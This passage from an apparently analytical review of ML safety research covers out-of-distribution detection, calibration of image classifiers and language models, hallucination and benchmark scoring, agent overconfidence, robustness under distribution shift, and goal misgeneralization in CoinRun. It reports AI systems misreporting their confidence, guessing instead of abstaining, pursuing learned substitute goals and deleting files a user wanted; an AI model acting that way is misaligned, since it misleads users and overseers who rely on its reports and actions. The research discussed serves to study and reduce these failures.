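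*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposes an energy score that uses information softmax discards. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits 12, 8 and 7 give the same probabilities as 5, 1 and 0. The negative energy, in its simplest form, is log Σ_j exp(z_j), which is about 12.0 for the first set and 5.0 for the second. In one example from the paper, a classifier was almost equally confident about a CIFAR-10 photograph (1.0) and an image of a house number (0.99), but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, using the energy score instead of softmax confidence reduced the average share that passed at the 95% setting from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose by only about one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets.

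Such results were hard to compare because researchers chose their own test sets. *OpenOOD* reported that some had published results only on data where their methods did well, and that scores on some benchmarks were above 99%, leaving little room for improvement. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) retested 40 methods under common rules. It forbade adjusting a method's settings on the test data, as some earlier work had done, including ODIN. It also separated unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data (near-OOD) from obviously different ones (far-OOD). For CIFAR-10, photographs of other kinds of object are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it sorted the test sets by how difficult they were for detectors.

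The table gives some of the AUROC scores in percent. ASH, from 2023, simplifies the activations inside the classifier before scoring.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Energy score | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

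No method did best on every test. ODIN did worse than the baseline in three of the four columns, and ASH was excellent on ImageNet but poor on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, seven years of work had raised the far-OOD score by about ten points and the near-OOD score by about two. Zhang and colleagues got the best near-OOD result, 82.2%, by combining ASH with AugMix, a way of varying the training images. They suggested that near-OOD detection lagged partly because earlier researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

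They also ran a harder test in which the familiar images included blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of the same classes. A good detector should still treat a blurry picture of a dog as familiar. Most methods lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet because they tended to flag these images as unfamiliar.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scoring rules cannot fix these failures. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane a cat if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. Softmax and energy scores measure the classifier's uncertainty about which known label to assign. Other methods measure how far an input's features (the classifier's internal description of it) lie from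 those of the training data. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different distribution than the training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped almost completely, and a common distance-based detector scored an AUROC of 54%. Detectors can also mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones. A classifier is rightly uncertain how to label an ImageNet photograph that contains several objects, even though the photograph comes from the same source as its training data. Uncertainty scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%.

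Li and colleagues estimated the best that any detector could do by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector does not have the unfamiliar ones in advance. Even with this advantage, the classifier made errors, which they call irreducible. That word is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier, or one with access to earlier layers of the network, might detect differences that a linear one misses. Real detectors did much worse than the linear classifier, mostly because they had no information about which features would matter.

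The usual remedies have drawbacks. In outlier exposure, researchers train the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection in most cases but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than ten percentage points. Adding an "other" class worked only when the unfamiliar examples in training resembled those the classifier received in use. For example, a classifier trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters.

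Estimating how common an input is among the training data also fails in general, though it seems more principled. Suppose familiar data follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centered on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns equal likelihood to −2 and 2, yet 2 is far more likely to come from the unfamiliar data. The right answer depends on the ratio of the two distributions, and the training data come from only one of them.

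This argument is persuasive against the claim that a classifier's uncertainty shows where an input came from. It is weaker against using that uncertainty to decide whether to trust the classifier's answer. A person may need to check a familiar photograph with three objects in it, but not a slightly unusual input that the model handles correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting wrong answers as a separate task from the start, and the argument hardly affects it.

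Researchers also disagree about how much larger models will help. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2, an image model pretrained on a very large collection of pictures, beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier in every detection test. They thought that CLIP, which learns from images and text together, might do better once researchers designed detectors for it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) cites several such detectors. Li and colleagues agreed that pretraining helps, but found the improvement slow. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, a linear classifier's error was still above 5% on ImageNet's harder unfamiliar images.

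### Models trained on much of the internet

Pretraining on this scale also changes what it means for an input to be unfamiliar. CLIP may have been trained on thousands of pictures of an object that a benchmark treats as unfamiliar, because the benchmark applies that term to anything outside the task's list of labels. A language model's training data, drawn from much of the internet, includes text on almost every subject, and it is hard to check whether a given request resembles something in that text. Its deployers can still ask whether a request falls outside the job they gave the model, or whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong.

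Designers of automated assistants have long had to detect requests that their systems do not handle, such as an unrelated question put to a bank's assistant. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) reports that energy scores separated these out-of-domain requests from ordinary ones better than softmax scores did. However, when the training data included no out-of-domain requests, some were still classified as ordinary.

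A test by Li and colleagues shows how an input can come from an unfamiliar source without the model necessarily getting it wrong. They trained BART, a pretrained language model, to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, uncertainty scores also accepted over 95% of the pairs from a second dataset, SNLI, and over 92% of those from a third, QNLI. The scores therefore almost completely failed to detect that the data came from elsewhere. But SNLI poses the same task with sentences from another source, so many of BART's confident answers to it may have been correct. Its confidence on QNLI is harder to defend, because that dataset pairs questions with sentences that may answer them, a task that the labels BART had learned do not fit.

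### How the prediction fared on OOD detection

OOD detection has received attention from mainstream machine learning. Zhang and colleagues counted hundreds of papers on it. The main contributors to both versions of OpenOOD worked at universities in Asia and the United States, and the first version also had authors from the Chinese company SenseTime. The second received funding from the U.S. National Science Foundation, the American military, Singapore's education ministry, Google and Meta. One author also thanked a philanthropic fund called SFF, probably the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk. Li and colleagues, who criticized the field, worked at New York University and the bank Capital One.

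Progress has been mixed, since detection scores rose much more for obviously strange inputs than for those close to the training data. Even the scores on obviously strange inputs can make a detector look better than it would be in practice. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers and found that detectors based on uncertainty scores, when set to accept 95% of familiar images, let through more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. If a service received a million ordinary inputs and 100 unfamiliar ones a day, such a detector would raise about 50,000 false alarms and catch fewer than 40 of the 100.

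False alarms on this scale affect how well the research fits the safety problem, because the safety case for these detectors assumes that people will respond to the alarms. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) calls for detectors that warn the operators of hazardous systems without wearing them out with false alarms, and that catch people misusing AI in new ways, such as for cyberattacks or weapons development. Such people have a reason to make their inputs look ordinary, whereas the unfamiliar images in the standard benchmarks are just pictures of things the model wasn't trained on. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that existing detectors are easy to defeat with adversarial attacks. Academic researchers have mostly studied the problem without an opponent, so their work applies much better to an unusual hospital scan than to deliberate misuse.

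The field's origin is the weakest part of the case for the prediction. *Concrete Problems* called for work on distribution shift in June 2016. Hendrycks and Gimpel released their baseline that October, cited *Concrete Problems* twice in their opening paragraph, and wrote that estimating when a model is wrong "is of great concern to AI Safety". They also mentioned medical diagnosis, so safety was not their only stated reason, and one sentence in an introduction would not show much about their motive by itself. But Hendrycks kept working on the problem and later wrote at length about catastrophic risk from AI. He is the first author of the work behind 8 of the 40 methods in OpenOOD v1.5, including AugMix, and he co-wrote the first version of OpenOOD.

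Mainstream researchers would probably have reached the problem without Dan Hendrycks. They had studied novelty for decades, and OpenMax brought open-set recognition to deep learning before the softmax baseline appeared. But they would have lacked the simple baseline and standard tests that let hundreds of later papers compare methods on the same task. The mainstream took up OOD detection in a form that a safety-motivated researcher had helped shape.

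## Calibration and uncertainty estimates

The softmax baseline for OOD detection uses a classifier's confidence only to rank inputs. Other decisions depend on the confidence value itself. If a hospital has a doctor check every scan on which a model's confidence is below 95%, it expects the model to be wrong on at most 5% of the remaining scans, which is a safe assumption only if the model is calibrated.

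### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here n is the number of predictions, |B_m| is the number in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of them that are right, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 of those (85%) are right. The other forty have an average confidence of 0.60, and 22 of those (55%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

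A low ECE does not make a model useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. So researchers often also report AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Overconfident image classifiers

Neural networks used to be fairly well calibrated, but *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern ones were not. It compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a modern 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The modern network was more accurate but much too confident. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for the older design.

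The training objective probably explains this. A classifier's penalty on each training image is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label. Raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the answer. Once a large network classifies almost all its training images correctly, further training mostly raises its confidence, and it then gives similarly high confidence to new images that it gets wrong. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. Engineers who cared mainly about accuracy therefore had a reason to keep training.

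Guo and colleagues also found a simple remedy, called temperature scaling. It divides every logit z by the same number T, the temperature, before the softmax step:

confidence = max_k exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The logits 5, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.98 at T = 1 but 0.82 at T = 2. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest average penalty on labeled examples held out from training, which takes a fraction of a second. Dividing the logits by T never changes which one is largest, so the classifier's answers and accuracy stay the same. The 110-layer network's ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method with thousands of adjustable numbers fitted the held-out examples too closely and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

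### Calibration under distribution shift

Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out examples resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google Research and DeepMind tested what happens when they do not. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to test images at five levels of intensity, then measured the ECE of several methods on each of the 80 distorted sets. The table gives each method's median ECE in percent and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

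| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Calibration got worse with stronger distortion under every method, but it worsened least with ensembles. An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting points, whose probabilities are averaged. If three of five networks give a label a probability of 0.99 and the other two give it 0.01, the ensemble's probability is about 0.60. The networks are more likely to disagree on unfamiliar images, so the ensemble is less confident about those images, as it should be. Five networks gave most of the benefit but required five times as much computation as one.

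The advantage did not hold for all kinds of data. On a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, the median ECE was 9.7% with no correction, 10.0% with the ensemble and 11.3% with temperature scaling. In a test on bacterial DNA that mixed familiar and unfamiliar species, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more. Hendrycks and colleagues drew on this work in 2021 when they called calibration on unfamiliar data the greater challenge.

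### Language models before and after feedback training

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so researchers can measure its calibration on multiple-choice questions from the probabilities it gives the letters A, B, C and D. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this with models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse.

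They also trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. For each trivia question, they collected 30 of the model's answers and used the fraction that were correct as the target. The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poor on other tasks. On a story-completion task, the AUROC was 61% after training on trivia alone and 85% when the training included that task. Self-assessment had the same weakness under distribution shift as the image classifiers.

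These were pretrained models, which had learned only to predict text. Developers usually then train such models further on people's ratings of their answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained this way looked badly miscalibrated, though a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. OpenAI reported a similar effect in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The pretrained model was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, but post-training (all training after pretraining) significantly reduced its calibration.

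The mathematics of pretraining helps explain the difference. Suppose a word follows a certain phrase 70% of the time. A model that gives the word a probability of 0.9 and everything else 0.1 has an average penalty of −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1, or about 0.76. If it gives the word 0.7, the average falls to 0.61, the lowest possible value. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general version of this argument, that if adjusting a model's probabilities would improve calibration and reduce the penalty, the model is not yet fully pretrained. The image classifiers were trained with the same kind of penalty but became overconfident, probably because they went through the same images hundreds of times. Training on human ratings shifts probability toward the preferred answer even when several answers are plausible, so it does not push the model toward accurate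 probabilities in the same way.

Later experiments support this account. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model. The pretrained version and one trained to imitate example responses were better calibrated than a third also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found the worst calibration after DPO.

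Researchers can repair some of the damage without labeled answers by using a pretrained model as a reference. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that this reduced the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0%, even though the reference was a much smaller model from another company. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) continues this work and warns that better calibration may also make users trust answers that are still wrong. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, so these figures are better evidence about the effects of post-training than about products on sale in late 2026.

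It is less clear how much calibration improves simply because models get better. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), exam answers that GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for answers that its predecessor, GPT-3.5, assigned a similar probability. But *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that pretrained models with a billion parameters or fewer were already well calibrated when their answers were grouped by meaning.

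### Hallucinations and the reward for guessing

Most people ask language models for sentences, not letters, and a model can word the same answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring uncertainty over meanings. Their method has the model answer a question ten times and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes the entropy

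H = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all ten answers mean "Paris", the entropy is 0, even if they are worded differently. If five mean "Paris" and five mean "Lyon", the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is a reason to be wary of the answer.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 79%. Entropy based on exact wording reached 69%, and asking the model to judge whether its answer was true reached 70%. Semantic entropy detects only errors that vary from one attempt to the next, so it is zero if a model learned a common misconception and repeats it ten times.

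Good calibration does not prevent hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. A model with no information about someone's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it gives each date a probability of 1/365, but a date it produces at random will nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, showed that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid such errors by answering "I don't know".

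"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that hallucinations persist after post-training largely because of the way developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The paper proposes that each question state a confidence threshold t and that a model lose t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so the model does better to abstain and score zero. An answer with a 95% chance earns 0.5 on average, so it is worth giving.

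The proof that right-or-wrong scoring favors guessing is sound, but it does not show how much of the problem the scoring causes. Developers can train a model with one reward and test it with another, and companies have their own reason to discourage invented facts if customers complain about them. Even so, the proof weakens the commercial case for the prediction, because companies that want reliable products also compete on published accuracy scores, which can reward guessing.

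### Agents that predict their own success

When an AI agent carries out a task over many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program, its user needs to know how likely the whole task is to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked agents for this probability before, during and after their work. All the results showed overconfidence, and some agents predicted success on 77% of tasks but succeeded on 22%. Estimates made beforehand, when the agents had less information, tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterward, though the differences were not always significant. Calibration was best when the prompt told the agent to look for bugs in the work.

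*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), released this October, sets out a more precise target. At step t, the agent's confidence c_t should satisfy

c_t ≈ P(Y = 1 | h_t)

where h_t is everything that has happened so far and Y is 1 if the agent eventually completes the task. Earlier work asked whether the current step was correct, which has no clear answer when many routes lead to a solution. Evaluation is harder too, because an agent can score well overall just by giving lower confidence on hard tasks, without being able to tell when a particular attempt is going wrong.

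### Who did the work

Calibration fits the prediction better than OOD detection does, mainly because of its origin. Meteorologists and statisticians studied the accuracy of probability forecasts decades before deep learning, and temperature scaling simplifies a method from 1999. Guo and colleagues at Cornell cited self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as reasons for their research. The U.S. National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the Gates Foundation funded the work.

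The later history is more mixed. Ovadia and colleagues cited *Concrete Problems* as a reason to care about distribution shift, and used distorted images from a benchmark that Hendrycks had helped build. Kadavath and colleagues wanted to train honest AI systems, and their group included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*. Farquhar and colleagues described their method as partial progress on scalable oversight, and their first author is probably the same Seb Farquhar who added up AI safety funding in 2018. Safety-motivated researchers thus did some of the most important work on language models, but not all of the earliest, since DeepMind had already reported promising calibration in its language model Gopher.

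The available paper counts do not cover calibration, but Hendrycks rated it a crowded area in 2022, and the steady supply of new methods since then suggests that it still is. Adjusting a single number nearly eliminates an image classifier's calibration error on familiar data, but calibration remains difficult on unfamiliar data and in long agent tasks.

### Uncertainty about what the user wants

Most of this research concerns confidence about facts or about success at a defined task. Businesses have a reason to pay for it, because a legal assistant that invents court cases is hard to sell. A safe system also needs to report its uncertainty about what its users want. If someone tells an agent to clean up a folder, there may be a 99% chance that it deletes the old files successfully but only a 60% chance that the user wants them deleted. Perfect calibration about the first would not stop the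 agent from deleting files the user wanted to keep.

The second kind of uncertainty is harder to measure. Guo and colleagues could check a classifier against known labels, and researchers can check a coding agent by running tests on its program. No comparable labels or tests exist for a user's wishes, which the user may not have worked out. A system's statements to its user also may not match the estimates that guide its actions. Hendrycks and colleagues listed honesty as a separate problem from calibration because models sometimes give worse answers than they can. If training had rewarded a false answer, so that a model gave it consistently, semantic entropy would not reliably detect it.

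The nearest established work is in reward learning. Some forms of inverse reinforcement learning assign probabilities to several goals a person might have instead of settling on one. This could give a system a reason to ask before it acts. But common benchmarks discourage asking as well as abstaining. As Kalai and colleagues point out, right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for asking for clarification, so an agent that asks which files to delete gets the same score as one that deletes the wrong ones.

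## Performance and goals under distribution shift

An agent that deletes the wrong files may make no technical error, but skillfully do something its user did not want. Distribution shift can cause this kind of failure as well as the more familiar kind, in which a model gets worse at its task. Critch's car, which learned to drive on dry roads, might lose competence and skid when it rains. But if every destination in its training happened to be next to a gas station, it might instead learn the wrong goal, and in a new city drive flawlessly to the nearest gas station wherever its passenger wanted to go.

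Mainstream researchers have studied the loss of competence under distribution shift for decades. Safety-motivated researchers were the first to study wrong goals as a separate problem. The four tests give different results for the two problems.

### Measuring lost competence

The distorted pictures that Ovadia and colleagues used to test calibration came from a benchmark for accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, motion blur and compression artifacts, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, so that the benchmark would measure how a classifier copes with something new. For each corruption c, a classifier's score is

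CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c} / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

where E_{s,c} is its error rate at severity s and AlexNet is a well-known network from 2012. The mean over the 15 corruptions is 100% for AlexNet by definition. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 77%, so it made about a quarter fewer errors on corrupted images.

ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on clean images (24%, compared with AlexNet's 44%), so Hendrycks and Dietterich calculated a relative score that subtracts each network's clean error rate before comparing them. Suppose AlexNet gets 80% of foggy images wrong, and a newer network with ResNet-50's clean error rate gets 62% wrong. The ordinary score is 62/80, or 78%, which looks like progress. The relative score is (62 − 24)/(80 − 44), or 106%, because fog raises the newer network's error rate slightly more than it raises AlexNet's. By the relative measure, the real networks had made no progress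 between AlexNet and ResNet.

A model that withstands computer-generated fog may still fail under changes that occur naturally. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with natural shifts. Some test a model on data from places or sources absent from its training data, such as a new hospital. Others test whether a model works for every group in its training data, including the small ones. The table gives results for five of the datasets. The last column shows the best result from three training methods designed for distribution shift.

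| Task | Source of the shift | No shift | Shift, ordinary training | Shift, best special method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying animals in photographs | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Finding tumors in tissue samples | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Flagging toxic comments | Worst-served demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
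| Completing computer code | New projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

The scores are accuracies in percent, except in the first row, which uses a measure that weights every species equally. Ordinary training beat all the special methods on eight of the ten datasets, though sometimes by less than the variation between training runs. The main exception was the toxic comments dataset, where a method that gives extra weight to the groups with the most errors raised the worst group's accuracy by 14 points.

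These drops don't show how much a typical shift lowers performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance fell sharply. They left out a driving dataset, for example, because changes of weather, time and location hardly affected how well a model identified the kinds of object in a picture. They suspected that such changes would lower performance more on harder driving tasks, such as locating each object.

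### Special methods and ordinary training

One of the three special methods in WILDS was designed for domain generalization, and the other two for related problems. In domain generalization, researchers train a model on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches of the same kinds of object, and test it on a domain it has not seen. Ordinary training pools all the examples and minimizes the average error. Most special methods add a penalty that pushes the model toward features that work the same way in every training domain, in the hope that they will also work in the unseen domain.

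Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested whether these methods helped. They found that published comparisons used different networks and different ways of choosing settings. Some papers didn't explain how the settings were chosen, so their results might have depended on looking at the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven image datasets and nine algorithms, one of which was ordinary training. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

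When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using only held-out data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best special method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%, and the worst averaged 65.5%. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, including 85.7% against 84.5% on the one with photographs, paintings and sketches. The researchers attributed this to a larger network, careful tuning and varied training images, all standard ways to improve accuracy on familiar data.

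"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" leaves open the possibility that methods designed for distribution shift could work. One of its tests used Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which a digit's color predicts its label during training but is a misleading cue at test time. When the experimenters chose settings using data from the test domain, invariant risk minimization reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. Without that data, which nobody has when a shift is unforeseen, both methods reached about 52%. Every method depends on an assumption about what will stay the same, and the training data cannot confirm that assumption.

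### Accuracy on the line

If ordinary improvements help as much as special methods do, accuracy on familiar data should predict accuracy on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, rescaling both axes with the probit function. On many pairs of datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of the dataset, the line accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Changing the size of the network, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the same line.

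A simplified model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose that each of two classes is a cloud of points around its own center. The shift multiplies the distance between the centers by α, multiplies the spread of the clouds by γ, and also moves the centers in a random direction. If the data have many dimensions, a random direction hardly affects a linear classifier, and

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data)

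Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier that is 90% accurate on familiar data has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 82% on shifted data. A better classifier that is 95% accurate on familiar data reaches about 88% on shifted data, which is higher than before but still below its accuracy on familiar data.

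This supports the prediction, because engineers who care only about ordinary accuracy also improve performance under distribution shift. But the linear relationship does not always hold. On the tumor dataset from WILDS, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. A developer who tested only at familiar hospitals could not have told which models would work at the new one. Certain kinds of noise also weakened the relationship, and it can disappear if an adversary who knows the classifier chooses the direction of the shift.

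The relationship can even reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy training data, combined with many features irrelevant to the correct answer, can make models that do better on familiar data do worse on shifted data. The line holds on many benchmarks, but developers can't assume it will hold for a new application.

### What pretraining changed

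A large and varied pretraining dataset may already include the kind of shift that would otherwise make a model less accurate. Miller and colleagues compared models trained from scratch with models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task). Pretraining improved accuracy on both familiar and shifted data in every comparison. On the CIFAR-10 and satellite datasets, though, the pretrained models followed the same linear relationship between familiar and shifted accuracy as the models trained from scratch, so they were no more accurate on shifted data than their accuracy on familiar data would predict.

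For the animal photographs, Miller and colleagues suggested instead that ImageNet contains pictures from many viewpoints, which could help a model cope with a new camera position. Satellite images are all taken from directly overhead, so this variety would be less useful there. If this is right, varied data help most when they happen to include the kind of variation that the new setting introduces.

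Fine-tuning may remove some of the extra robustness of pretrained models. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet classifiers to CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning, the accuracy gap between the original and newly collected test sets shrank. Two versions of CLIP that they tested also fell slightly above the usual line. A study from the same period found that pretrained models became more accurate during fine-tuning but lost some of their extra robustness.

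These experiments date from 2021, and developers have since trained models on far more data. As with OOD detection, this makes the old benchmarks harder to interpret, because the training data may now include the camera positions or unusual drawing styles that were meant to be new to the model.

### The verdict on lost competence

Mainstream researchers gave the problem plenty of attention. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who worked at Facebook, reviewed a hundred articles on domain generalization published over about a decade and collected results for more than thirty algorithms. Miller's co-authors came from three universities and the Toyota Research Institute. Most of the progress came from better models and more data, while methods designed for the problem added little. Commercial developers want better models anyway, so this supports the prediction more strongly than success by a small specialist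 field would have.

The work only partly fits the safety problem. Most benchmarks measure average accuracy, whereas a serious accident may depend on one rare case. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of a car that should obey a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, but not one on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. They accepted that companies have an incentive to make systems partly robust, but doubted that it extends to extreme events outside anyone's experience. They called for benchmarks with "wild" shifts that cause large drops in accuracy instead of "mild" ones.

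Work on distribution shift began mostly in mainstream machine learning. Researchers built datasets with shifts in language and satellite imagery well before *Concrete Problems*, and domain generalization dates from about 2011. Safety-motivated researchers and funders contributed some of the best-known tests. ImageNet-C's first author was Hendrycks, and Open Philanthropy and the U.S. National Science Foundation both helped fund WILDS. Without safety-motivated researchers and funders, the field would still have existed but with fewer good benchmarks.

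### The coin at the end of the level

Hendrycks and colleagues also asked for research on what they called competent errors, as when a digital assistant can book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. Langosco, Koch and colleagues say that *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of such errors in reinforcement learning. They define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

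Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left side of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. In training, however, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

At test time, the experimenters put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same behavior and reward, and the agent had learned to go right, which was probably easier to learn.

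This was not reward hacking, because the reward was correct and the agent got a low score by the designers' own measure.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent's two parts had learned different substitutes for the intended goal. One part, the actor, chose the moves, and the other, the critic, estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, and a visible coin made no measurable difference to those values. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been seeking the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. Instead, it went straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

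Agents in other games also learned substitutes for the intended goal. One agent received a reward for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was sensible. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the corner of the screen.

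### Is it really a goal?

A broken agent can also end up in the wrong place, so Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test to distinguish goal misgeneralization from other failures. They calculate how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals, and how probable the path would be if it were choosing moves by an arbitrary rule. A low reward counts as goal misgeneralization only if the first probability is higher.

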